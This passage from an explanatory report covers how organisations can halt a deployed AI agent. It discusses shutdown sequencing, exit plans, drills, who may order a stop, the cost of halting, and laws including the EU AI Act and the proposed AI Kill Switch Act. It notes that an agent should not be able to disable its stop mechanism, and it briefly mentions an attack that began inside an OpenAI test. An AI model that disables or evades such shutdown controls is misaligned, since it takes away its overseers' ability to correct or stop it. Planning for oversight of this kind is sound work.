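3. Let the agent finish its current group of customers, unless the order is to stop at once.
4. Copy its notes and logs.
5. Stop renewing its tokens and revoke its credentials, starting with payments.
6. Shut down its servers, then check login records and bills for anything still running.
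7. Start the minimum invoice service.

The order matters because one step can undo another step's protection. In July 2013, a crew parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on its air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. At the billing company, shutting down the agent's server might similarly switch off a check that prevents double invoices.

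Unlike a refinery, whose pipes and chemistry change slowly, an agent can gain a new connection in a minute. The company therefore has to update the sequence whenever its inventory of the agent's accounts and jobs changes.

### Exit plans in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires an exit plan for each technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching other rules or harming its service to clients. The firm must also identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and test the exit plan.

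The billing company could adopt the same requirements before it gives the agent any work, even though it isn't a financial firm. But an exit plan wouldn't cover everything. A firm leaving a supplier can often keep using the old service while it moves, whereas a halted agent stops working before the company has moved the work elsewhere, and its data may be unreliable.

DORA is unusual in requiring this much. Perez finds that US continuity rules for hospitals, electricity grids and banks cover emergencies and recovery, but that none requires these organisations to be able to provide their services without AI. In *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, Lipczynski advises companies to work out how they would keep operating if their access to AI changed overnight. Lipczynski works for a software-support company and offers no evidence on how well such plans work.

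### Is there evidence that preparation works?

There is little evidence about AI agents. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, customers with another model ready mostly kept working, but they had been using Fable 5 for only three days.

In a clearer example, Perez describes how a man fell and became trapped on a Boston-area escalator in February 2026, and riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, and news coverage of the death may have helped as much as the campaign.

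Two evacuations on the London Underground show how preparation can fail. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little response and climbed out onto the track. Something similar happened at another station ten years later, and investigators thought failure to apply the lessons of the first evacuation might have contributed. The alarm worked as designed both times, but nobody told the passengers that the driver had received it.

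### What a drill should measure

Until the company has tried its shutdown sequence, it can't know whether its list of jobs is complete or whether the clerks can still run the invoices. A drill should measure at least four things, shown here with invented results.

| Measure | How to measure it | First drill | Third drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the order to the agent's last action in any outside system | 3 hours | 25 minutes |
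| What kept running | Logins, charges and messages after the halt | 2 jobs and 3 tokens | 1 token |
| Service lost | Invoices that went out late | 1,900 | 200 |
| Time to resume | From the order until the minimum service works without the agent | 4 days | 1 day |

Drills usually begin with the order to stop, so they don't test whether anyone would give it. In the earlier calculation for day 180, late or missing orders accounted for most of the risk. The company could test this by planting errors in practice invoices and timing how long someone takes to ask for a halt.

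The company can walk through the sequence on paper, then try it on the test copy, then on the live system at a safe point. It should try an immediate stop on a live group of customers only after that, because it would be reckless to begin by stopping live payments at 10 p.m.

Suppose each drill costs $2,500 in staff time and another $5,000 by delaying the migration a day. Three drills then cost $22,500. If each day without the minimum service costs $50,000 and the drills cut the interruption from four days to one, they save $150,000 in a real halt. If the chance of a halt is 20%, the average saving is $30,000, which is $7,500 more than the drills cost. At 10%, the average saving is $15,000, which alone wouldn't pay for them.

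Running fewer drills would take less work but leave more untested. If the agent gains five credentials a month and drills run every three months, up to 15 credentials could be untested at a time.

### Who should hold the authority?

The person who notices a problem may not be the person who knows how to stop safely. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. The billing company could divide its authority like this:

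| Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|
| Hold payments and messages for an hour | Any clerk or call-centre supervisor |
| Stop at the next safe point | The manager on duty |
| Stop at once | The finance director or either of two deputies |
| Restart | Any two of those three |

One person should be enough to stop the agent. If three people are authorised to stop it and each can be reached at night 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least one is 99.2%, compared with 89.6% for at least two. Requiring two people for a restart does less harm, because a restart can usually wait until morning.

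The two people should restart the agent once someone has fixed the fault, not after a set time. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they likewise set no date for its return and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again.

Perez argues that a stop order needs one check that it is genuine and another that the sender has authority over that particular step. Neither check should depend on the agent, and the agent shouldn't be able to disable the mechanism that carries out the order. The director and deputies could each have a physical security key that works with the cloud and login services, plus a spare in the office safe.

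### The case against making shutdown easy

Shutdown controls that are easy to use invite misuse. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Hiding the controls is also dangerous. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. An organisation can limit the disruption from a prank or a mistake by letting clerks pause the agent for only an hour.

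Attackers may also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Backups cost money even when they sit idle. Suppose the clerks cost $50,000, the drills $22,500, the substitute $30,000, and better records and smaller groups $27,500, for a total of $130,000. These measures cut the cost of a halt by $2.55 million, so they pay for themselves if the chance of needing to halt the agent is above about 5%. They would be a waste for an agent that only writes a nightly status report.

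A lower stopping cost also means more false alarms. If the director halts the agent whenever suspicion reaches 5%, about 19 of every 20 halts will find nothing wrong. Twenty halts at $450,000 each cost $9 million and prevent one loss of $10 million. Halting at this threshold is still worthwhile on average, but staff may lose patience long before they see the benefit.

Some losses also continue after a halt ends. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a similar suspension. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

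### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include a stop button or similar procedure that the deployer's staff can use. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, Article 26(5) requires them to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A billing migration probably falls into neither group.

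Even when these duties apply, companies will have much discretion over how to meet them. Perez points out that deployers judge for themselves whether they have to suspend a system, and that no public authority has the power to use the stop button.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of these provide a way to stop a system in operation. California's law, by contrast, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the 40 documents specifies who may authorise putting a stopped system back into service, or on what evidence.

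### Two American proposals

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more gradual. Its sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, describes its principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

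| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop | Developers of covered models and some operators of large computing clusters | Companies that sell access to a system that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million the previous year |
| What they must be able to stop | Training, the model, and versions of it under the developer's control | The model's output, users' access, a particular account or pattern of use, or the whole system |
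| What starts a shutdown | Conditions the developer sets in advance | An order from the Homeland Security secretary after a serious incident |
| How it weighs disruption | The developer considers whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure | The secretary considers this when writing the rules, and also considers requiring a move to a backup or an earlier version |

The federal bill requires the secretary to consider disruption when deciding what companies should be able to do, but its section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. That section requires only that an order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the secretary has to weigh the danger but not necessarily the disruption from stopping the agent.

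A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied, which the government would then verify. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

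Lieu's bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before he introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside an OpenAI test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

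At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Members have also introduced two related bills (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act is also meant to keep humans in control of complex systems.

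The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to the billing company's model provider but not to the billing company. If the secretary ordered the provider to shut its model down, the agent would stop too, perhaps with little warning. The bill wouldn't require the billing company to have clerks who could still send the invoices.
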